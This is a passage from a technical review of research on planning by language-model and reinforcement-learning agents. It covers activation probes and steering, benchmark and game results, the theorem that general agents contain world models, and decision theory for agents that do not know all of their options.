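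Luo and colleagues devised Natural Value Transport to learn the natural direction. In the grid, they compared prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in the first and blocked in the second. In the shop, they compared two products on the same page. For each pair *i*, they recorded the difference in value, Δvᵢ, and the difference in activations, Δhᵢ. They then found the matrix B that minimises

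Σ ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the second term discourages large entries in B. (The full formula also gives each pair a weight.) To steer the model, they choose a change in value δv that favours the better action and add αBδv to the activations, where α sets the strength. In the shop, they add half of this change to one product's activations and subtract half from the other's.

At later layers, this change shifted the models' preferences towards the action the probe ranked higher. Random changes of the same size did not consistently do so, and neither did a version that scrambled the learned relationship.

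The researchers then combined the two parts, using the probe to pick the better action at each decision and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it.

| Model | Success in the grid | Average reward in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The largest gain in the shop, from 0.358 to 0.452, came from 454 tasks in which Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between products at least once. Steering changed 55% of its choices at these points. The grid results come from only 100 maps, so GPT-OSS-20B's gain is six more successes. The researchers also replaced proposed grid moves into known obstacles or off the board with the best valid move, which may account for some of the improvement.

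These gains show that the activations contain information that the right intervention can use to improve the choice, but not that the model had already finished evaluating its options. The probe was trained on correct values or on dozens of sampled outcomes, so it works somewhat like the critic in RP1, which is trained separately to predict which action is best.

### Knowing and doing

Other researchers have found similar gaps without reading activations. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gave language models a choice between actions with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. The models had to calculate a score for each action that combined its average reward so far with a bonus for rarely tried actions, then take the action with the highest score. Their written calculations were correct 89% of the time, but they often failed to act on them.

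A much newer model shows a related pattern. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 18 systems on 19,663 situations from simulated homes, customer service, web browsing and other settings. They asked the system to choose the next action for each situation, and separately asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. Most of the systems choose from a list without writing reasoning, but GPT-6.1 reasons first.

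GPT-6.1 chose correctly 88.4% of the time, more often than any other system. When it chose wrongly, it had answered all the factual questions correctly in 85.2% of cases. That is not by itself strong evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, because GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94.3% of situations overall. If its wrong choices had nothing to do with misreading, about 94% of them would have followed correct answers. Misreading still mattered, since GPT-6.1 chose wrongly 29.9% of the time when it got at least one fact wrong, compared with 10.5% when it got them all right.

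A second test by Li and colleagues isolates the gap better. They generated situations in which the answers to the factual questions fully determine the right action. Some models answered every question correctly and chose perfectly when they received only the facts. Yet their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to find the facts in the full history and choose an action in one go. A short program that combined the models' own factual answers chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time. No probe supplied information in this test, so the models' weakness must lie in combining facts they could already report.

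In realistic settings, agents often lacked a goal for the next stage. In a simulated household, JEV, a fast commercial model, was 16 points more accurate when given the next subgoal, but at most 5 points more accurate when given any set of facts.

### What stronger models can do

The models that Chen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues studied are well behind today's best. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports chess tests in which models chose from a range of candidate moves. GPT-OSS-120B did about as badly as random choice against Stockfish rated 1320, while Gemini 3.1 Pro held its own against Stockfish rated 2200. The Qwen2.5 models in the grid and shop date from 2024 and have no separate reasoning mode, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Their failures may be weak evidence of how a model that reasons at length would perform.

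Stronger models can produce long and correct plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared models with conventional planning programs on 360 new tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and solving Sokoban levels. Each task specifies a starting state, a goal, and the conditions and effects of every action, and a program checks whether the plan works. The models had no tools, while the planning programs had up to 30 minutes per task.

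| System | Tasks solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The last column shows results when random strings replaced all object and action names, which makes it harder to rely on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with this change. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Gemini was still weaker than the conventional planner in some areas. For example, it solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, while the planner solved 22.

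A model can produce a long, correct plan without comparing alternatives. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often unstacked everything onto the table and then built the required towers. This method always works, so the model doesn't need to weigh other options. A model could produce hundreds of correct steps this way and still be shortsighted in a game where each move depends on the opponent's reply.

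Some planning abilities may also improve more slowly than others. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to judge which actions are possible and what their immediate effects are. They barely improved the ability to judge whether a distant state can be reached or what any successful plan must pass through. Probes also outperformed the models' own answers in this study, judging proposed solutions correctly 66% of the time compared with 50%. The study did not include models as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

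Frontier models have continued to improve at games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models in November 2026 across ten games, including chess, poker and Connect Four. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. OpenAI's o3, which had played in Chen and colleagues' tournament, had 165. The 259-point gap means Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 82% against o3, counting a draw as half a win. The ratings compare the models only with one another and don't show whether the stronger models look further ahead, consider more moves or judge positions better.

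A language model can also learn from the consequences of the moves it considers. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained a model called QUEEN with a verbal form of backing up. The model proposes three promising moves, analyses the position after each, and combines these analyses into an explanation of which move is best and why the others are worse. Further training teaches the model to produce this improved explanation directly, and the process repeats.

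Over seven rounds of training, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast online games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. QUEEN has only 4 billion parameters, but it gets its representation of the board from one of Leela's networks, which is itself a very strong player. QUEEN already had this network when its rating was 1782, so the later gain came from the training rounds, which used Stockfish to check the proposed moves.

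## Must a capable agent contain a model of what its actions do?

An agent can do well at one task while knowing little about what its actions do. In the two-step tree, for example, two stored numbers are enough to pick R every time. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent does well at many different goals, some of them many steps away, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does could estimate the probability of each outcome of each action.

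### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities stay the same over time, the agent sees the full state, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal instead of rewards, and its deterministic policy uses the goal and the history to choose each action.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen, then turning on the dishwasher in the next step. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also include alternatives: a maintenance robot might succeed by either repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

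The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

The agent must succeed at least 72% of the time if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and the failure rate δ is 0.1. This requirement is the same regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

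### Ten presses of a button

Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and the door closes again before the next press. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. If the agent takes action L first, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in ten presses. If it takes R first, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its first action is a bet on whether that number will exceed k.

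| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | R |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | R |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | L |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | L |

The observer repeats the offer with different values of k. A perfect agent switches from R to L at k = 3, so the door must open with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 presses, the agent would switch at k = 30, and the range would narrow to between 0.296 and 0.306.

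An imperfect agent's choices give a less precise estimate of the probability. If δ is 0.5, the agent may make the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. This condition holds at k = 2 and k = 3 but not at k = 1 or k = 4, so the agent could first choose L at k = 2, 3 or 4. If it first chooses L at k = 3, the observer can only conclude that the probability is between about 0.20 and 0.42.

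The switch reveals the probability the agent acts on, whether or not it is correct. An agent that acted as if the door opened 60% of the time would switch at k = 6. At k = 5, it would bet on more than five openings and win 4.7% of the time, while the other bet would win 95.3%. The regret bound rules out mistakes this large unless δ is about 0.95 or more, so the recovered probability must be close to the true one.

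### How accurate the recovered model is

Each press takes two subgoals, one for pressing the button and one for the outcome, and the first action adds another. Ten presses therefore make a goal of depth 21. For an outcome with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The table gives the largest possible error for the door, where P is 0.3.

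| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one at depth 2,001 has the same error bound as a perfect agent at depth 201. The bound is less useful for rare outcomes. If the door opened once in a thousand presses, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 would be 0.003, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might act as if the door never opened.

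Real agents often do well on some goals and fail completely on others. In that case, δ is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. The researchers tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely at every depth, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models' mean error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

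Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found that simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the agent to bet on either one opening or s failures in a row. With the 30% door, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.343 and of four is 0.240, so a perfect agent changes its bet between s = 3 and s = 4. That change alone places the door's probability of opening between 0.28 and 0.32.

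Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets wins half the time regardless of their odds, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. At δ = 0.5, it would therefore satisfy the regret bound even though its choices reveal nothing about what its actions do.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

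The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue goals for the next step. Suppose such an agent wants a door to be open after its next action, and it can press a red button that works 90% of the time or a blue one that works 10%. It presses the red one, and would do the same if the chances were 51% and 49%, so it only needs to know which button is better.

When a goal involves many presses, the agent's choice depends on how the button's probability compares with a threshold that the observer can move, but a one-step goal has no such threshold. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough range for the transition probabilities from the choices of a perfect one-step agent. Such an agent might still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to make the right choices.

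### Extracting a model, storing one and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. However, the statement that an agent contains a world model could mean three different things:

- an observer can extract a model from the agent's behaviour;
- the network stores the model in a form that researchers can read from its activations;
- the agent consults the model when it chooses.

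The theorem proves only that an observer can extract a model. An enormous lookup table could list the best action for every goal and every history. An observer could recover a probability near 0.3 from the actions it lists for the bets on the door. But no entry in the table contains that probability, and looking up an action involves no prediction.

No real network could hold such a table for long goals, so a network probably has to compute its choices from something more compact, which might well resemble a world model. But this argument is about efficiency and isn't part of the proof. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

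Evidence about whether an agent stores and uses a model of what its actions do has to come from inside the network. In a network that plays Sokoban, researchers found kernels that encode how a push moves a box, and when they changed the paths those kernels build, the agent's moves changed. A model may also be stored in an unexpected form. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on Sudoku that organises its representation of the board by rows, columns and boxes, so a researcher who looked only for separate cells could miss it.

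### Turning action values into a world model

Richens and colleagues treat the agent as a black box. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, instead start from the action values that many model-free agents learn. These values normally follow from the transition probabilities by backing up:

action value = Σ P(next state) × [reward + γ × value of next state]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over all possible next states. If the rewards and all the values are known, the probabilities are the only unknowns.

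One goal may not be enough to find the probabilities of an action's outcomes. Suppose an action can lead to states X, Y and Z. For one goal, these states are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the action's value is 5. The action might always lead to Y, or it might lead to X half the time and Z half the time. For a second goal, the states are worth 0, 8 and 0. If the action's value for this goal is 8, it always leads to Y, and if the value is 0, it leads to X or Z with equal probability.

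Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment where each action has only one possible result, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. When results are random, their general proof needs at least as many goals as states, and the goals must differ enough from one another.

One test of the idea used Reacher, the task with a two-part arm. A model-free agent learned to reach four positions, and a second network then searched for the world model that best matched the agent's action values. The action values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Training pushes the values of successive states to be consistent, and this consistency probably survived even where the values were wrong overall.

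The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal on three new goals, including turning the joints at a certain speed, although the original agent had only learned to reach positions. Agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error across networks of different sizes.

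This is strong evidence that a model-free agent's values can contain detailed information about its environment, but it doesn't show that the agent used that information as a model. The original agent had action values only for its four positions, and someone had to extract the model and train a new policy before the model could help with speeds. The method also requires an agent that learns action values and can see the full state of its environment.

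### High rewards from a poor model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether agents with a built-in world model necessarily have a good one. They studied DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on simple tasks, which were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-part arm.

The researchers gave each world model the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, and had it predict the later latent states without any new observations. They then compared these predictions with the latent states the agent computed from the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. In the cart task, predictions from camera images diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

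Velocities were particularly hard to decode from the latent states. Compared with a control trained on shuffled answers, the probes' errors for positions were usually 0–7%, while their errors for velocities were 3–22%. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the network has to work out the speed from several images.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also learn policies and values, which may compensate for the bad predictions. LeWM learns to predict without rewards and then plans using its predictions, so it can't compensate in this way, and its predictions weren't good enough to earn high rewards. MuZero's model was similarly unreliable away from the agent's usual behaviour. The test episodes here came from random actions, so they may include many situations a trained agent would rarely meet.

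These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies only to agents that can reach a wide range of goals. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each learned only one task at a time.

### Accurate predictions without the right laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different test. If a network has learned how a world works, how it learns new tasks in that world should reflect this knowledge. So they trained networks a little further on small sets of new examples and examined how the networks generalized from them.

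Their main example was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. On five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

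The test is somewhat harsh because the force depends on a planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. Representing mass would therefore do little to help a network that only has to predict positions. The result shows that the transformer didn't learn Newton's account of the orbits, but it may still have learned something general about them.

The board game Othello avoids this problem, because the board determines which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games, and its top-ranked move was legal about 90% of the time. They then gave each board a random label and trained the network to predict the labels from a few examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that represents the board should give those sequences the same label. The transformer scored 0.703 out of 1 on this test, compared with 0.708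 for a transformer that had not been trained on any games.

The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They seemed to keep enough information about the board to list the legal moves, but to lose some of the rest. This doesn't necessarily mean that their internal map is wrong. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) shows that a network can have and use an accurate map even when its behaviour suggests an incoherent one. It also reports that transformers place states with the same available actions close together, which limits the harm when the network confuses them.

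### Representing a structure and failing to use it

A network can also form a suitable representation and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave language models an unfamiliar structure in the prompt and then a simple task that depended on it. The open models encoded the structure in their activations but struggled to use it. Even the best closed reasoning models couldn't do the task reliably.

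A follow-up study, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), used a network of connected points that the model had to infer from the prompt. It tested separately whether a probe could recover the network and whether changing that representation altered the model's predictions. The study reports that including a few worked examples in the prompt elicits use of the representation, so a failure to use one can depend on how the prompt presents the task.

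The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows why behaviour alone isn't enough to tell these failures apart. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each move's effect is easy to predict, but the shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks.

Results on the puzzle vary widely. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), the best model solved one of nine test puzzles, and that one had a single disk. A transformer in *Planning with Transformers* (2026) solved 92% of puzzles with 1 to 15 disks, and most of its errors came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. According to *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B solved about 95% of a modified version when they reasoned at length. A network could fail a puzzle because it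 doesn't know the effects of a move, can't combine many moves, or has trouble with the numbers.

### Hidden states and missing actions

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes proved a version of the theorem without this assumption, but it applies to an odd kind of goal, one that an agent could achieve without ever finding out that it had. An agent that can't see the button or the door can still press the button ten times by wandering at random, because there is no deadline. It only has to make the right bet at the start, which requires knowing the probability.

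The result holds because the goals refer to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know anything about the hidden world. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

Networks can learn to track hidden states when this helps them predict. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from two interacting programs whose internal states never appeared in the data. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities for these hidden states with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the activations for one program's state, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new state implied. These transformers only predicted sequences, so the experiment doesn't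 show whether an agent would use such beliefs to choose actions.

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of actions. Suppose the two-step tree has a third option for the first move, M, which the agent doesn't represent. The agent will fail every goal that requires M, so δ is 1 for those goals and the theorem guarantees nothing about what M does. An observer could still recover what L and R do by comparing the agent only with other agents that lack M. But if M is the only way to unlock a door, the agent can't reach the room behind it, and the recovered model need not include anything that happens there.

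## How can an agent plan when it does not know all its options?

An agent that doesn't represent a move can't include it in its decision tree, however far ahead it searches. Decision theorists call this unawareness. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which an agent knows that a move exists but not where it leads, and the usual methods for planning under uncertainty don't cover unawareness.

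### A missing branch is not an unlikely one

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) distinguishes three situations. Under certainty, the agent knows the structure of its whole decision tree. Under uncertainty, it doesn't know which tree it faces, but assigns a probability to every possible tree. Under unawareness, its probabilities leave out at least one possible tree.

An agent can represent uncertainty about the tree as chance events in a single larger tree, but only for possibilities it has thought of. In the two-step tree, L is normally worth 4 and R is worth 10. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that L will turn out to be worth 1,000. The value of L becomes 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 13.96, and the agent takes L. If the agent has never thought of this prize, it values L at 4 and takes R, however large the prize is.

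Unlike the unaware agent, the agent that has included the chance event can also decide in advance what to do if the prize appears.

A Bayesian agent can't add missing options through ordinary learning from evidence either. It learns by conditioning: after learning that A is true, it sets its probability for B to P(A and B) / P(A). This only moves probability among possibilities the agent already represents. Their probabilities still add up to 1, so none is left for a new possibility.

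Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) point out in *MDPs with Unawareness* that an agent unaware of some of its actions plans with the ones it knows if it doesn't suspect that any are missing. If it does suspect this, it can look for more, and then has to decide how long to keep looking.

### The "explore" action

Halpern and colleagues start from an ordinary Markov decision process, but the agent initially knows only some of the actions available in each state. They add an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. Exploring can have a downside. For example, a chess player may use up ten minutes thinking without finding a new move.

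An agent may have many more possible actions than useful ones. A video game might accept any combination of key presses, mouse movements and eye movements tracked by a webcam. Few of these combinations do anything, and a new player may think only of the arrow keys.

In the model, the difficulty of the search is represented by a discovery probability D(j, t). This is the chance that the next attempt to explore reveals a new action, when j actions remain undiscovered in that state and the last t − 1 attempts have found nothing. How D changes with t depends on the problem. Someone looking for the power button on a phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so D rises. If the agent tests potential actions at random, D stays the same. A mathematician who has searched for a proof for years may start to doubt that one exists, so D falls.

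### Two searches for one action

Suppose exactly one action is missing. The chance of still not having found it after n attempts is

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, n))

Suppose an agent's attempt t to find an unknown action succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)², given that all earlier attempts failed. The first three attempts then fail with probabilities 3/4, 8/9 and 15/16, so the chance that all three fail is 5/8. For n attempts, most of the terms in the product cancel, and the chance that all fail is (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)). This falls toward one half as n grows, so an agent that explores forever still has a 50% chance of never finding the action.

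If attempt t instead succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the probability that the first n attempts all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). This approaches zero as n grows, so an agent that keeps exploring will eventually find the action. The table compares both cases with a search that has a constant 1% chance of success on each attempt.

| Attempts | Still missing, D = 1/(t + 1)² | Still missing, D = 1/(t + 1) | Still missing, D = 0.01 |
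|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% | 0.004% |

If the known action gives a reward of 4 per step and the missing one gives 10, no strategy in the first case has an expected average reward above 7 per step, even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and that its reward is 10. Similarly, a mathematician can know how valuable a proof would be without being able to find it.

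### When the agent can learn to play well

Halpern and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on. Only the values for one missing action matter, because the model assumes that having more actions to find never makes finding one harder. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, restate the result in three parts:

- If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee a reward within some fixed distance of the best possible.
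- If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX learns to play near-optimally.
- Near-optimal play is learnable in polynomial time if and only if the sum of the first T terms is always at least m₁ ln T + m₂, for some constants m₁ > 0 and m₂.

"Near-optimal" means the agent's expected average reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best possible. "Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and a few similar quantities.

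The sum never exceeds 0.645 when D is 1/(t + 1)², but it grows like ln T when D is 1/(t + 1), which is just fast enough for polynomial time. The sum can also grow without limit but too slowly to be useful. For example, if the chance of still missing the action after n attempts is 1/ln n, reducing it to 1% takes e¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, compared with 99 attempts if the chance is 1/(n + 1).

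### How URMAX works

URMAX extends an earlier algorithm called RMAX, which has a full list of actions but has to learn what they do. RMAX assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough in a given state will earn the maximum reward, so its plans lead it towards unfamiliar actions. After enough attempts, it replaces the assumption with the results it has observed and plans again.

URMAX treats "explore" as one more unfamiliar action. It explores K₀ times in a state before it gives up there, where K₀ is the smallest M that satisfies

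D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, M) ≥ ln(4N / δ)

and N is an upper bound on the number of states. It then sets the reward for exploring in that state to minus infinity, so that it never explores there again. If the state had an undiscovered action, the chance of having found one by then is at least 1 − δ/(4N).

With 10 states and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is ln 800, or about 6.68. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, K₀ is 669. If attempt t succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), K₀ is about 1,220. If that probability is 1/(t + 1)², the sum never reaches 6.68, so K₀ doesn't exist and the agent has no sensible time to stop.

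The agent doesn't need to know how many states or actions there are, or how large the rewards can be. The URMAX algorithm starts with low guesses for these numbers, raises them in each round, and abandons a round early if it finds, for example, more states than it assumed. After each successful round, it follows the resulting policy long enough that poor rewards during the next round will barely affect the long-run average.

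The agent must be given D, which is a serious limitation. The theorem depends on an infinite sum, but any finite run of failures could occur whether the sum is finite or infinite. The agent therefore can't learn from its failures alone whether it is in the hopeless case.

The polynomial-time guarantee can also have little practical use, because it treats D as fixed. Suppose a language-model agent needs one particular command out of 10¹⁰⁰ and tests them at random. D is then a constant 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The sum is infinite and grows fast enough for polynomial time, but K₀ is more than 10¹⁰⁰. The agent needs a way of proposing commands that is much better than chance.

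A robot may not know all its useful actions, because an action such as a step is a sequence of joint movements. With 10 possible positions and up to five time slices, there are 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,110 sequences, and most would make a walking robot fall over. Rong and colleagues say that a robot is aware of a useful sequence only if somebody has programmed it in or the robot has simulated it. The designer also has to decide how finely to divide time. A car can take a gentle bend with coarse time slices, but it needs finer ones to drift round a sharp corner, because the wheel has to turn at precise moments. Rong and colleagues applied the model to a humanoid robot that learned to walk.

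### Decision trees that grow

An agent may also discover new possibilities while doing something else, and it has to choose before it knows what they are. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, calls a decision tree "enlivened" when it gains branches that the agent's earlier model left out. In the paper's main example, taken from Greek myth, Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. The sorceress Circe tells him about the danger and then about ways to escape it.

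| What the sailor knows | Best plan |
|---|---|
| The route past the island is shorter than the detour | Sail past the island |
| Sailors who hear the Sirens stay on the island and die | Take the detour |
| Wax can block the crew's ears | Sail past with everyone's ears blocked |
| The crew can also tie Odysseus to the mast | Sail past with only the crew's ears blocked, so that Odysseus hears the song and survives |

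The sea and the island are the same in every row, but the best plan changes each time the tree grows.

Hammond concentrates on agents that recognise that their tree may grow but can't fully describe how. The theory doesn't apply to an agent that has no idea its tree could grow, and an agent that can describe all the new branches can just add them to the tree.

To represent the intermediate case, Hammond inserts an "enlivenment node" in the middle of a branch. With probability 1 − η, the agent continues along the original branch, and with probability η, it enters a new part of the tree. Since the agent can't describe the new part, it cuts that part off and replaces it with a single number, its estimate of how much the new part would be worth. The value of the branch is then

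(1 − η) × value of the original continuation + η × estimated value of the new part

Suppose the agent in the two-step tree thinks that L has a 20% chance of leading to an unforeseen outcome, and estimates that such an outcome would be worth 40. L is then worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2, and the agent prefers it to R, which is worth 10. If the chance is only 10%, L is worth 7.6, and the agent chooses R.

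Hammond compares these estimates to the ones chess programs use at the positions where their search stops. But a chess program can learn what a position is worth by playing millions of games, while an agent has much less evidence about the value of an option it has never thought of.

The agent may still have some evidence about η. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that growth in awareness always comes as a surprise, yet agents seem to learn which situations are likely to bring it. A robot might often find new uses for its tools in an unfamiliar workshop but almost never on its usual assembly line.

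Hammond's main result is that the standard argument for maximising expected utility also holds for finite trees with these nodes and estimates. The recommended procedure is to build a limited model that allows for surprises, choose the action with the highest estimated value, and revise the model before the next decision. This procedure combines the agent's estimates but does not provide a way to get good ones, and Hammond acknowledges that a fuller account of rationality would require the estimates to be justified. In the example, changing η from 10% to 20% reverses the choice.

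### Updating beliefs after a discovery

An agent that discovers a new possibility must decide how much probability to give it and where that probability should come from. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) defines each possible state as an assignment of one consequence to every action, so two actions with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If it discovers a third action instead, each old state splits in two, giving 2³ = 8 states.

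Agents can also discover that an action may have a consequence they had considered impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about the bowls and about yellow fever, but didn't realise that the mosquitoes that carried the disease bred in the water.

In all these cases, Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same:

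P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. Suppose an agent thinks that a lever has a 60% chance of opening the left door and a 40% chance of opening the right door. It then realises that the lever might open a trapdoor, and gives this a 10% chance. Under the rule, the other two probabilities fall to 54% and 36%, so the left door is still one and a half times as likely to open as the right.

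The rule doesn't determine whether the trapdoor should get 1%, 10% or 50%, but it fits Hammond's formula, which multiplies everything on the original branch by the same factor, 1 − η. Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent's preferences between gambles with known odds stay the same as its awareness grows.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that reverse Bayesianism is reasonable in the restricted models its supporters use, but isn't a general requirement of rationality. They imagine someone wondering whether a cinema will show a film in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Thinking of a new genre, drama, would expand the set of possibilities, while realising that the language could be easy or difficult would refine the possibilities already there.

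A refinement can make old knowledge relevant. Suppose someone at first thinks the film at a cinema is equally likely to be in French or German. When they consider how difficult the film might be, they remember that the cinema shows only easy films, and that 80% of German films but only 40% of French ones are easy. Their odds of German to French change from 1:1 to 2:1.

A supporter of the rule could divide this into two steps. Thinking of difficulty leaves the ratio at 1:1, then ordinary conditioning on the remembered facts changes it to 2:1. But Steele and Stefánsson hold that awareness growth replaces the old set of possibilities with an entirely new one, and can change how the old propositions relate to one another. If so, there is no clear line between the beliefs a discovery affects and those it doesn't.

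In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to other counterexamples, from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, by dividing the problem differently. The agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set. Reverse Bayesianism is a proposal about the second step, and Roussos argues that this proposal needs a theory of the first.

An agent may also doubt its original probabilities. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several candidate sets of probabilities and acts on the one it is most confident in. A discovery can change which set that is. The agent then appears to violate reverse Bayesianism, even though it has applied the rule to every set and to its confidence in each.

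Reverse Bayesianism at least gives a planning agent a default that takes little computation, because the agent can rescale its old estimates instead of starting again. It is least reliable when a discovery changes how the agent should interpret its existing evidence.

### Incomplete preferences

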